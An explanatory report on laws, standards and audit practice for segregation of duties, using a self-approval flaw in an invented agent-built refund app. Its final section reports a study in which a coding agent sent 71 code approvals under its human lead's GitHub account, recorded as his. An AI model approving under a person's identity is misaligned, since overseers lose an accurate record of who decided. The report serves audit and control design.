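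## What laws and control standards require

Ben may break an external rule by approving his own claim, depending on who employs him. Some laws and standards require a second person to approve. Others call for separating conflicting duties but let the organization decide which duties conflict. Still others require only that the organization's controls work. If Ben's employer is a private company outside finance that takes no card payments, it may have no external obligation unless it has promised a customer to meet one of these standards.

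### Rules that require a second person

The Reserve Bank of India's *Non-Banking Financial Companies* directions (2026) use the term maker-checker. They are legally binding, took effect on July 31, 2026, and govern companies that lend or invest without a banking license. Under Chapter IV, companies in the lowest regulatory layer with assets of at least 5 billion rupees may complete a transaction only after "independent verification and approval by at least two individuals".

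The word "independent" closes a gap in the older rule. The Reserve Bank of India's *Master Direction* (2017) required that each transaction need at least two people to complete it. Read literally, that allowed Ben to submit and approve a claim as long as a clerk made the payment, as the history-based form of separation described earlier does. The new wording rules this out, but it could also mean that two people must approve in addition to the maker. The name "maker-checker" suggests one maker and one checker, and the central bank's interpretation is final.

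The directions don't limit "transactions" to dealings with customers, so the rule probably covers expense claims as well as refunds. The same chapter requires a board-approved policy for software changes and a clear, documented delegation of authority for user permissions. It doesn't explicitly require the approver and requester to be different people in either case.

Oddly, Chapter V, which covers the larger finance companies, has no maker-checker clause. Those companies must identify possible role conflicts and then eliminate or manage them. Ben's two roles are such a conflict, but the company chooses the remedy. (Commercial banks come under separate Reserve Bank of India directions (2026) issued the same day.)

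In the European Union, the clearest rule concerns deployments. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage technology risk. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the details and is directly binding on those firms. Its Article 17 requires mechanisms to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. It covers all changes to software, systems and security parameters, however small. The rule is still current, since the May 2025 correction reported by Regulation Tomorrow amended only an article on incident management.

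The article refers to functions, so it is unclear whether teammates can approve each other's changes. On a strict reading, Ana can't approve Ben's code if they both belong to the department that requests and implements changes. On a looser reading, a function is a person's role in a particular change, so Ana can approve anything she neither requested nor worked on. The purpose given in the preamble, to prevent conflicts of interest and keep the evaluation objective, fits either reading. A firm that relies on reviews between teammates should ask its supervisor which reading applies.

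Neither reading lets Ben approve his own change, so GitHub's option to bar only the person who started a deployment from approving it isn't enough by itself. Article 17 allows emergency changes if the firm has adequate safeguards and assesses and approves the change afterwards. An override with a later review can therefore comply, though someone independent should do the review.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is narrower. It binds shops, payment processors and others that handle card data, through their contracts with banks and card companies. Version 4 requires documented approval by authorized parties for each change to a live system. An authorized developer could meet that requirement by approving her own change. But when a company reviews its custom code by hand, the reviewer must be someone other than the author, and management must approve the code before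 release. The standard also requires companies to separate roles between live and test environments, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live.

PCI DSS protects card data, so it has no rule about who approves a refund to a card. It requires authorized personnel to approve access rights, but doesn't explicitly prohibit them from approving their own.

### Duties to separate where they conflict

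A 1982 law requires US federal agencies' internal controls to conform to standards set by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO publishes these in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. According to GAO, the current edition applies from fiscal year 2026, which starts in October 2025.

Managers must consider which duties are incompatible and separate them. GAO lists authorizing transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the assets involved. The stated aim is that "no one individual controls all key aspects of a transaction or event". That aim alone requires only the weak form of separation, which Ben satisfies if a clerk pays his claim. The list is stricter because it separates recording a claim from authorizing it, so an agency should copy the list into its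 policy as well.

The Green Book also favors preventive controls over detective ones, which find problems afterwards. It describes automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones. A comparison in the approve endpoint is both preventive and automated, while a monthly search for self-approved claims is detective.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Federal agencies must use it for most of their systems, contracts often require contractors to follow it, and other companies may adopt it voluntarily. Control AC-5, as reproduced in The Art of Service's *AC-5 Separation of Duties*, requires an organization to "identify and document" the duties that need separating, and then "define system access authorizations to support separation of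 duties".

NIST leaves the list of duties for the organization to fill in. The list can cover all four workflows, but if an agency leaves out submitting and approving expenses, AC-5 doesn't require it to stop Ben from approving his own claim. An agency could also try to meet the second part of AC-5 with roles alone, which don't stop Ben if he holds both the submitter and approver roles. The entry on the list should therefore specify that both duties apply to the same item, for example "submitting an expense claim and approving the same claim".

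In its explanation of the control in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, NIST describes the risk as abuse of authorized privileges, which is what Ben does with his manager role. NIST adds that violations can span several systems. For example, Ben might register himself as a supplier in one application and approve his invoice in another, and neither would record him as both maker and checker of the same item.

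The international standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022 has a similar control, 5.3, which requires an organization to segregate conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily, often because customers ask for a certificate. They choose controls from its annex based on their own risk assessment and must justify any they leave out. The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, gives examples of duties that may need separating, including initiating, approving and executing a change, and requesting, approving and implementing access rights. These examples match the deployment and access-request workflows. The general wording covers expense claims and refunds if the company decides that those duties conflict and that the risk falls within its security program.

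DORA treats access in a similar way. Article 21 requires financial firms to separate duties so that nobody receives a combination of access rights that they could use to get around a control. A firm could comply by never giving one person both rights. It could also argue that Ben may keep both, but that argument holds only if a check on each item stops him from using them together. Article 20 supports that check by requiring firms to give each staff member a unique identity and to record every identity they assign. The software needs this information to recognize Ben's second login.

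Companies that follow several standards often use tables that match similar controls. OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* links AC-5 to ISO's control 5.3 and to one of the SOC 2 criteria discussed below. The Art of Service counts 40 related controls in 24 other frameworks and suggests starting from evidence the company has already collected. Reusing evidence saves work, but it can also repeat a mistake under each framework. A chart of roles will look equally convincing under all of them, and no reviewer will learn from it that a manager can approve his own claim.

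### Effective controls by any method

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is probably the best-known law in this area, though it doesn't mention approvals. It applies to companies that file annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mainly those with shares on a US stock exchange. Each year, management must assess whether internal control over financial reporting is effective. For larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

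Management has to make this assessment against a recognized framework. Most companies use the one that COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations, published in 2013. The Green Book adapts COSO's principles for government, so under both frameworks management should separate incompatible duties, or choose other controls where that isn't practical.

Sarbanes-Oxley therefore reaches self-approval indirectly. If a company relies on manager approval to keep false expenses out of its accounts, it has to be able to show that the approval works. The same applies to refunds if they are large enough in total to affect the accounts. It also applies to deployments and access requests for the systems that produce the figures, since someone who can change the expense service unreviewed can remove its checks. The law might not require anything about a small tool for ordering office lunches.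 (How auditors judge a missing control comes in the next section.)

SOC 2 also doesn't prescribe a method. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Software companies commission these reports mostly because customers ask for them. One criterion requires providers to consider least privilege and segregation of duties when they grant, change or remove access rights. Another requires them to authorize, test and approve system changes before putting them into use. Neither criterion explicitly requires the approver to be a different person.

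However, a provider can make SOC 2 stricter for itself. The accountant tests the controls that the provider describes, so a provider that writes "a second engineer approves every change" has to show that this happens. SOC 2 reports cover the service a provider sells, so they usually don't cover its employees' expenses. They may cover refunds if the service processes them and the provider includes the optional criteria on processing.

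### What small organizations may do instead

Most of these texts make some allowance for an organization's size, but they rarely let a small one go without any control. GAO accepts that an agency may have too few people to separate duties, but requires alternative controls that reduce the risk of fraud, waste or abuse. Where an agency can't prevent a problem, it should strengthen and speed up the controls that detect it. ISO's guidance similarly suggests monitoring, audit trails and management supervision. COSO's framework and the SOC 2 criterion based on it also allow alternatives.

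This allowance is for organizations with too few people to separate duties. If an office has only one manager, nobody else can approve her claims, so a monthly review by an outside accountant is a sensible substitute. An office with five managers can't easily justify the same substitute by saying that its software doesn't compare the approver with the claimant, since four colleagues are available to approve and adding the comparison takes a few lines of code.

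PCI DSS is looser in that it allows a company with few staff to have one person work in both live and test environments, if additional procedures keep that person accountable. Its example uses separate accounts for the two roles, which make the log clearer but don't add a second person, as with Ben's two logins.

DORA sets lighter rules for certain firms, such as small investment firms without close links to other institutions. These firms must still test, assess and approve changes in a controlled manner, but the European Commission left out the requirement that the approver be independent. The lighter rules also omit the ban on risky combinations of access rights. Firms under the full rules may take their size and complexity into account when designing their procedures. That probably lets a small bank use a simpler approval process, but it would be hard to justify one in which developers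 approve their own changes.

In India, finance companies with assets below 5 billion rupees need only an IT policy that takes the maker-checker concept into account, while companies just above that size must have the control itself. Sarbanes-Oxley exempts smaller listed companies, and many newly listed ones, from the auditor's opinion, but their management must still make the assessment. AC-5 has no exception for small organizations. NIST assigns it to systems where a security failure would have a moderate or high impact, so an agency's low-impact systems don't need it.

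### Applications built by employees or AI

The official texts from 2025 and 2026 discussed here contain no separate rules for approval features in AI-generated code. GAO's 2025 edition lists new technologies as a risk factor and mentions artificial intelligence as a possible means of attack. The controls NIST added to its catalog in August 2025 concern how organizations acquire systems and keep them sound, and none is in the access control family that includes AC-5. The Reserve Bank of India's directions for finance companies don't mention artificial intelligence. The general rules therefore apply to an approval feature whether a person or an AI wrote it.

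DORA comes closest to addressing the typical case, in which someone in finance builds an expense app without involving IT. Article 16 sets rules for developing and testing systems. Its last paragraph extends them to systems that "users outside the ICT function" (information and communication technology) develop or manage, with the effort depending on the risk. The wording covers an app that an employee makes with an AI app builder as well as a spreadsheet full of macros.

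Two of those development rules are relevant to self-approval. First, the firm's policy must require it to identify a system's requirements, especially for security, and have the relevant business department approve them. A prompt that asks only for "manager approval" records the requirements poorly, but a finance manager who has to sign a proper list might notice that the ban on self-approval is missing. Second, the firm must review the source code with both static testing (examining the code) and dynamic testing (running it). Scanners rarely detect a missing business rule, so this probably helps only if one of the tests has a manager try to approve his own claim.

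India's larger finance companies have a comparable duty. They must put any new application they introduce as a business product through their approval and quality assurance process. The Reserve Bank of India notes that business products can include applications for internal employees. The companies must also obtain written confirmation from the developer or vendor that an application is free of known vulnerabilities, malware and hidden channels. A vendor could honestly give that confirmation for an expense app that allows self-approval, because nobody has yet reported the flaw.

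The texts also differ on whether an AI reviewer could count as the second approver, as GitHub's Copilot can in some repositories. The Indian rule requires "individuals", which in its ordinary meaning excludes software. DORA's rule on changes is less clear because it requires independent "functions" without specifying that a person must approve. A financial firm that lets an AI reviewer give the only approval is relying on one interpretation of that wording. If an employee asks a coding agent for a change, it is safer to assume that the employee has both requested and implemented it, and that another person must approve it.

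### Requirements by workflow

The table shows what each text requires for the four workflows. "Separate if in conflict" means the organization decides whether the duties need different people.

| Text | Force | Expense claims and refunds | Deployments | Access requests | Small organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of India, finance companies in the lowest layer | Binding | Independent approval, at least two people | Change policy approved by the board | Documented authority to change permissions | Below 5 billion rupees, the IT policy must take maker-checker into account |
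| European Commission, DORA standard | Binding on EU financial firms | No specific rule | Approval independent of those who request and implement | No combination of rights that defeats a control | Lighter rules omit both requirements |
| PCI DSS version 4 | Contract, for those who handle card data | No specific rule | Documented approval; another person reviews if the review is manual | Approval by authorized personnel | One person may hold both roles with extra procedures |
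| GAO, Green Book | Binding on US federal agencies | Separate if in conflict | Separate if in conflict | Separate if in conflict | Alternative controls |
| NIST, control AC-5 | Binding on most US federal systems of moderate or high impact; otherwise by contract or choice | Separate if on the organization's list | Separate if on the organization's list | Separate if on the organization's list | No exception by size |
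| ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.3 | Voluntary certification | Separate if in conflict | Separate if in conflict; named in the guidance | Separate if in conflict; named in the guidance | Monitoring, audit trails or supervision instead |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404, with COSO | Binding on companies that report to the US securities regulator | Effective control, if it matters to the accounts | Effective control, for systems behind the accounts | Effective control, for systems behind the accounts | Many are exempt from the auditor's opinion only |
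| SOC 2 | Voluntary report | Expenses usually outside; refunds sometimes included | Authorized, tested and approved | Segregation of duties taken into account | Alternative controls |

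## How auditors test the control and grade its absence

An auditor of a company's financial reporting examines an approval feature because the company relies on it to keep false transactions out of its accounts. For companies listed in the United States, the auditor follows PCAOB's *AS 2201*. PCAOB, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, supervises the firms that audit those companies. (An amendment that takes effect on December 15, 2026 changes a paragraph on planning and adds one at the end, but doesn't alter the rules discussed here.)

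Suppose a publicly listed retailer had a coding agent build its refund application. Customer service staff such as Ana enter refunds, and eight managers, including Ben, approve them. The managers also enter refunds when customers complain to them directly. The application can send up to 5,000 dollars per refund to any card. It checks that the approver is a manager, but not whether the same manager entered the refund. The retailer pays about 60,000 refunds a year, averaging 300 dollars each, for a total of about 18 million dollars. Its financial year ends on December 31.

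### Following one refund through the company

The auditor starts with the accounts, considers where a material error or fraud could enter them, and then chooses which controls to test. An error or fraud is material if it is big enough to matter to investors, and for this retailer she has set the threshold at 1 million dollars. The refunds clearly deserve her attention, because they total 18 million dollars and are paid to private cards.

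The auditor doesn't have to test controls whose failure couldn't lead to a material misstatement. If the retailer's expense claims total $600,000 a year, she may never open the expense application. A manager could approve his own claims there for years without an outside auditor noticing.

To test refunds, the auditor will probably begin with a walkthrough. She follows one refund from the customer's request to the company's ledger, using the same screens and documents as the staff. At each important step she questions the people who do the work, watches them, reads the records and may repeat a check herself.

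If the auditor follows one of Ana's refunds, she will see Ana enter it and Ben approve it, and nothing will look wrong. PCAOB recommends also asking about the other kinds of transactions the process handles, so she needs to ask what happens when a manager enters a refund. Ben may answer that he always passes it to a colleague, but an auditor can't conclude that a control is effective from an answer alone. PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest, as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and repeating the control. So she asks Ben to enter a refund in a test copy of the application and approve it himself, and the application lets him.

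### A missing check is a flaw in design

The PCAOB defines a control as deficient in design if a necessary part is missing, or if the control wouldn't meet its objective even if it worked as designed. It considers a control deficient in operation if the design is sound but the control doesn't work as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence.

To assess the design, the auditor assumes that authorized and competent people operate the controls exactly as prescribed. Ben is authorized to approve refunds and completes every step the application requires, yet he can still pay himself. The flaw is therefore in the design, and it existed from the day the application went live, before anyone had approved their own refund.

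| What the auditor finds | Kind of deficiency |
|---|---|
| The application never compares the approver with the person who entered the refund | Design |
| The comparison is in the approve endpoint but not in bulk approval | Design |
| An administrator turned off a database trigger for an import and forgot to turn it back on | Operation |
| Carla approves Ana's refunds without opening them, although the procedure requires her to read them | Operation |
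| A written policy bans self-approval, the software doesn't enforce it, and some managers ignore it | Both |

In the last row, the policy fails in operation because managers ignore it. Its design was also weak against fraud, because it relied on the honesty of the people it was meant to restrain.

A recent enforcement case, though not about approvals, shows what a failure in operation can look like. *SEC’s Recent Public Company Settlement Provides Guidance for Corporate Resolutions* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, describes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) settlement with Key Tronic, a manufacturer. For several months, employees broke company policy by recording materials as work in progress when they did not intend to start production. Skadden concludes that the SEC expects companies to have controls and follow them consistently.

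### One exception in a sample of 25

If the auditor hadn't asked about managers during the walkthrough, she might next test whether approval works in practice by picking 25 of the year's refunds at random and checking that a manager approved each one.

Managers approved 800 of their own refunds that year, worth 240,000 dollars. That is 1.3 percent of all refunds, so there is about a 71 percent chance that a random sample of 25 contains none of them. (A search of all the records would find every refund in which the two recorded names match.)

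If one does turn up, the auditor has to evaluate the exception. When she asks why Ben could approve this refund, she will find that the application lets any manager approve any refund he enters. The other 24 refunds in the sample had different people as maker and checker only because of who happened to handle them. Under AS 2201, a control can count as effective even if it sometimes fails, but it would be a mistake here to note one deviation in 25 and test a few more refunds.

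A sample with no exceptions doesn't show that the control works. The PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to infer that a control works from the absence of misstatements, so they have to test it directly, by having a manager try to approve his own refund.

An auditor learns nearly as much from testing each path of an automated check once as from testing it a hundred times, because the same code handles every refund. A control that a person performs needs more evidence, since a reviewer may read refunds carefully one day and not the next. For this reason, the PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk, provided the company also controls changes to the software.

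### Relying on an old test after the code changes

Suppose the retailer adds the missing comparison, and in May the auditor sees the application refuse a manager's self-approval on every path. Under AS 2201, she can rely on that result in later years without repeating the test, a strategy known as benchmarking. To do so, she has to verify that the check hasn't changed. She also has to keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and find them effective.

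A coding agent makes the first requirement hard to meet. In September, somebody asks the agent to let staff attach photos to refunds, and it rewrites the file that contains the approval function. The new version may keep the comparison, drop it, or move it to a function that nothing calls. Nobody can tell which from the request, and Deng and colleagues found that identical requests can produce different results. The auditor tested the old program in May, but the retailer no longer runs it, so she has to test the check again before giving an opinion on the controls as they stood on December 31.

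According to the PCAOB, benchmarking suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program, in an application that rarely changes and has a reliable record of when each program was last compiled. It works especially well for purchased software that the customer can't modify. An application that its owner keeps changing through prompts is a poor fit.

The second requirement matters because a check that works today may have been missing last week. A developer who can change the live application alone could delete the comparison on Monday, refund himself on Tuesday and restore the code on Wednesday, and the auditor's test would pass on any other day. Without separation of duties for deployments, the auditor can't rely on any automated check in the application, including the one that separates duties for refunds.

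Weaknesses in one system's controls can also make other controls ineffective. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2025) quotes a company that found weaknesses in automated controls, and in the related general controls, for tools that bring in data from outside processors. The company also had to treat other controls as ineffective if they relied on information from the affected systems, including some manual ones. Deloitte describes a similar effect when companies don't build controls into a new system. KPMG has also warned that implementing systems without enough control over changes leads to gaps in segregation of duties.

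The retailer can reduce the retesting by putting the comparison in a database constraint that the agent has no permission to alter. The auditor can then check that the constraint's definition is the same as last year's. It also helps if the retailer runs the negative tests before every deployment, keeps the results, and has someone other than the requester approve each change.

The auditor still has to look for new endpoints that write a forged approver name, since the constraint would accept one. She also has to check the data that the comparison uses. The PCAOB gives the example of an automated interest calculation, which depends on the accuracy of its rate table. A self-approval check similarly depends on the table that links logins to employees.

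### Three grades of deficiency

Once the auditor has found a deficiency, she has to grade its severity.

| Grade | Meaning | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control's design or operation doesn't let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work | Reports it to management in writing |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting to know about | Also reports it in writing to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts |
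| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Reports it to both and gives an adverse opinion on the company's controls |

A "reasonable possibility" is anything more likely than remote, and the auditor doesn't have to express it as a percentage. Several deficiencies can also combine into a material weakness. A material weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no material misstatement, so an adverse opinion on the controls doesn't mean the accounts are wrong.

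### Grading the invented refund case

The 240,000 dollars that managers approved for themselves is 24 percent of the materiality threshold, which might suggest that the problem can't be a material weakness. The retailer would have a stronger case if it compared all 800 refunds with the original orders and returned goods and found that every one was genuine, because the misstatement would then be zero.

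Under AS 2201, severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. Neither argument therefore settles the grade. To judge the size, the auditor considers the total amount of the transactions exposed to the deficiency and their volume so far this year or expected in future. The managers approved 240,000 dollars for themselves, but the application would have let them approve much more.

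False refunds wouldn't make the bank balance wrong, since the money really did leave the company. But the accounts would show thefts as refunds to customers, which would understate sales and hide the losses. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the managers could put through 1 million dollars of false refunds without anybody noticing:

```
Refunds that managers approved for themselves:
    800 × $300            =  $240,000

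False refunds needed to reach materiality, at the $5,000 limit:
    $1,000,000 / $5,000   =  200 a year, or about 4 a week

Their share of all refunds:
    by number   200 / 60,000                =  0.3%
    by value    $1,000,000 / $18,000,000    =  5.6%
```

The full 18 million is an upper limit, because an account generally can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount. It overstates the risk here, since Ana and her colleagues, who can't approve refunds, entered most of them. But eight managers can pay money to their own cards, and four false refunds a week would be easy to miss among more than a thousand. If nobody reviews refunds afterwards, the auditor would probably conclude that the chance of a material misstatement is more than remote and report a material weakness.

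Another auditor could reasonably disagree about the likelihood. The PCAOB notes that a small misstatement is often more probable than a large one, and a manager who steals a few thousand dollars may never try for a million. A lower grade would be easier to justify if the application sent refunds only to the card used for the purchase and capped them at the purchase price.

The next table changes one fact at a time. The grades are what an auditor would probably decide, since AS 2201 contains no formula.

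| Changed fact | Probable grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No manager has ever approved his own refund | Material weakness | The managers could still do so |
| Refunds total 600,000 dollars a year | Deficiency, possibly significant | Even if all of them were false, the total would be below 1 million |
| The application limits each manager to 20,000 dollars a year in self-approved refunds | Deficiency, possibly significant | Eight managers could reach only 160,000 dollars |
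| Someone independent checks every refund that a manager entered | Deficiency, possibly significant | The review would probably catch false refunds before they became material |
| The retailer adds the comparison in September, and the auditor tests it | No material weakness on December 31 | The opinion covers the controls as they stood on that date |
| The finance director used the gap to steal 5,000 dollars | Material weakness | Fraud by senior management is an indicator of one, whatever the amount |

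Fixing the code in September works only if the new check runs long enough before year-end for the auditor to test it. The fix doesn't cover refunds made from January to September. In the separate audit of the accounts, she can't rely on the check for those months, so she would probably examine more of those refunds directly.

A real audit of a NASA grant shows the same difference between the errors found and the grade. According to ProcurementExpress' *Finding 1168841 (2025-001)*, the auditor reported a material weakness because duties weren't sufficiently separated in the general ledger and grant accounting, but classed the breach of the cost rules as immaterial. Grant audits follow different rules from AS 2201, so the case is comparable to the retailer's but doesn't set a precedent for it.

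Small amounts don't necessarily protect a company from regulators. Skadden points out that the SEC charged Key Tronic even though the problem wasn't material to its accounts.

### When a later review is enough

The retailer might argue that its finance director reviews refunds every month and would notice a large fraud. A review like this can be a compensating control, and AS 2201 requires the auditor to consider its effect when deciding whether a deficiency is a material weakness. The review has to be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material.

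Many monthly reviews fail that test. Refunds average $1.5 million a month, so if the director investigates only totals more than 10 percent above the expected figure, up to $150,000 a month in false refunds could go uninvestigated.

| The director investigates an excess of more than | False refunds that could pass each month | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 150,000 dollars | 1.8 million dollars |
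| 5 percent | 75,000 dollars | 900,000 dollars |
| 2 percent | 30,000 dollars | 360,000 dollars |

The 5 percent threshold stays just below materiality but leaves little room for errors elsewhere in the accounts. At 2 percent, ordinary changes such as returns after the holidays would trigger an investigation in many months, and the director might get used to accepting a routine explanation. These figures also depend on the expected total being right. If the director bases it on last year's refunds and managers were already stealing then, the expected total will include their false refunds.

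In a better review, the reviewer compares each refund that a manager entered with the order, the returned goods and the owner of the card, which are harder for the manager to fake than a row in the application. The list should come straight from the database and include every refund, whoever is recorded as the approver, so that Ben couldn't keep a refund off it by recording Carla. The reviewer must finish in time to correct the accounts before the company publishes them.

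The reviewer also has to be independent. None of the eight managers should review his own refunds, and they shouldn't review one another's if they could agree to overlook them. A benchmark study of auditors' reports on service providers, republished by Mondaq, describes cases in which auditors criticized reviewers for reviewing their own access rights, and recommends adding a second reviewer.

The auditor will then want evidence that the review happened, and an email that says "Refunds look fine" would not be enough. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, external auditors expect whoever performs a management review to describe its objectives and procedures and to keep screenshots of the key reports. The reviewer should also define in advance which variances need an explanation, and then explain each one.

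If the review meets these conditions, the auditor has no reason under AS 2201 to reject it for coming after the payment. The standard allows both preventive and detective controls, and she chooses which to test by whether they address the risk, regardless of how the company labels them. If a reviewer discovers in January that Ben stole 50,000 dollars in November, the retailer can still report the loss correctly in its annual accounts. A later review can also catch two managers who approve each other's false refunds, which comparing user IDs can't do.

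An auditor may still insist on prevention, for several reasons. The review works only as long as somebody keeps doing it carefully, so the auditor has to test it at different times of the year. A manager who knows the threshold can stay just below it. The reviewer also depends on a list from the same faulty system, and the auditor has to establish that the list is complete and accurate. Baker Tilly advises that management may need to consider whether a judgment-based control is appropriate at all, or whether it needs additional automated or detective controls.

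This disagreement arises partly because the auditor needs accurate accounts, while the retailer also wants to keep its money. For this year's opinion, a careful review of every manager's refund could be enough to avoid a material weakness. The retailer should still add the comparison, because finding the theft in January may not recover the 50,000 dollars. Even at a company too small to separate every duty, AS 2201 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the alternative control works, and she would judge the later review of an emergency override in the same way.

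### How often companies disclose the problem

Listed companies regularly disclose a lack of segregation of duties as a material weakness. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2024) found that 279 of 3,502 annual reports (8 percent) disclosed at least one material weakness. Of the companies that did, 43 percent cited a "lack of segregation of duties/design of controls", up from 39 percent the year before. That is about 120 companies, or 3.4 percent of all the reports.

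In the 2025 edition, 238 of 3,307 reports (7 percent) disclosed a material weakness. KPMG again lists the category among the five most common causes but doesn't give its share. KPMG says most categories, including this one, changed by less than 5 percent, so the share is probably still near 40 percent.

These figures don't show how often software let people approve their own items. KPMG's category combines segregation of duties with control design in general, and a company can count under several causes. Moss Adams' *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses* (2025) also lists segregation of duties as a recurring cause, and links it to companies, particularly small ones, that struggle to find enough qualified staff. Bellin and Cahil's *Material weakness disclosures in an IPO* gives a similar explanation for drug and biotechnology companies, whose finance teams may be too small to separate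 duties when they go public.

Control weaknesses in general are much more common at smaller companies. According to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, 3.8 percent of the largest listed companies reported ineffective controls in fiscal 2025, compared with 37.3 percent of the smallest. Companies that had reported ineffective controls the year before filed 76 percent of management's adverse reports.

The betting company Elys Game Technology is an extreme example. Keohane (2023), in *Repeat adverse ICFR assessments*, counted 16 repeat reports of ineffective controls from the company between 2004 and 2022, 15 of which cited both segregation of duties and a shortage of accounting staff or expertise. In 2022, 69 percent of all repeat reports cited segregation of duties. A company can add a missing self-approval check to its software in a day, so weaknesses that last for years more likely come from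 having too few people.

Some disclosures come close to self-approval. KPMG quotes one company that disclosed "inadequate segregation of duties over the preparation, approval and posting of manual journal entries". Journal entries go directly into a company's accounts, so someone who can both prepare and approve them can change the reported figures on their own. KPMG's 2025 study also mentions systems that failed to enforce segregation of duties. None of these sources counts weaknesses in generated code separately.

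### Whose decision an approval records

An auditor who finds two different names on every item still may not know whether two people made the decisions. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied this problem at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where he is the technical lead. From October 3 to October 16, all 263 changes that people or coding agents merged into the main code had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27 percent), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using Manji's GitHub account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by him. Saved transcripts show that the agent sent these approvals, but not whether Manji or the agent made each decision, and he kept no record of that. The 71 approvals therefore don't prove that 71 human decisions were missing. The evidence comes from one company with three engineers, Manji wrote the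 study with AI assistance, and no auditor has assessed the records. Auditors still have good reason to ask whether any agent can use an approver's login, for refunds as well as code. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use.
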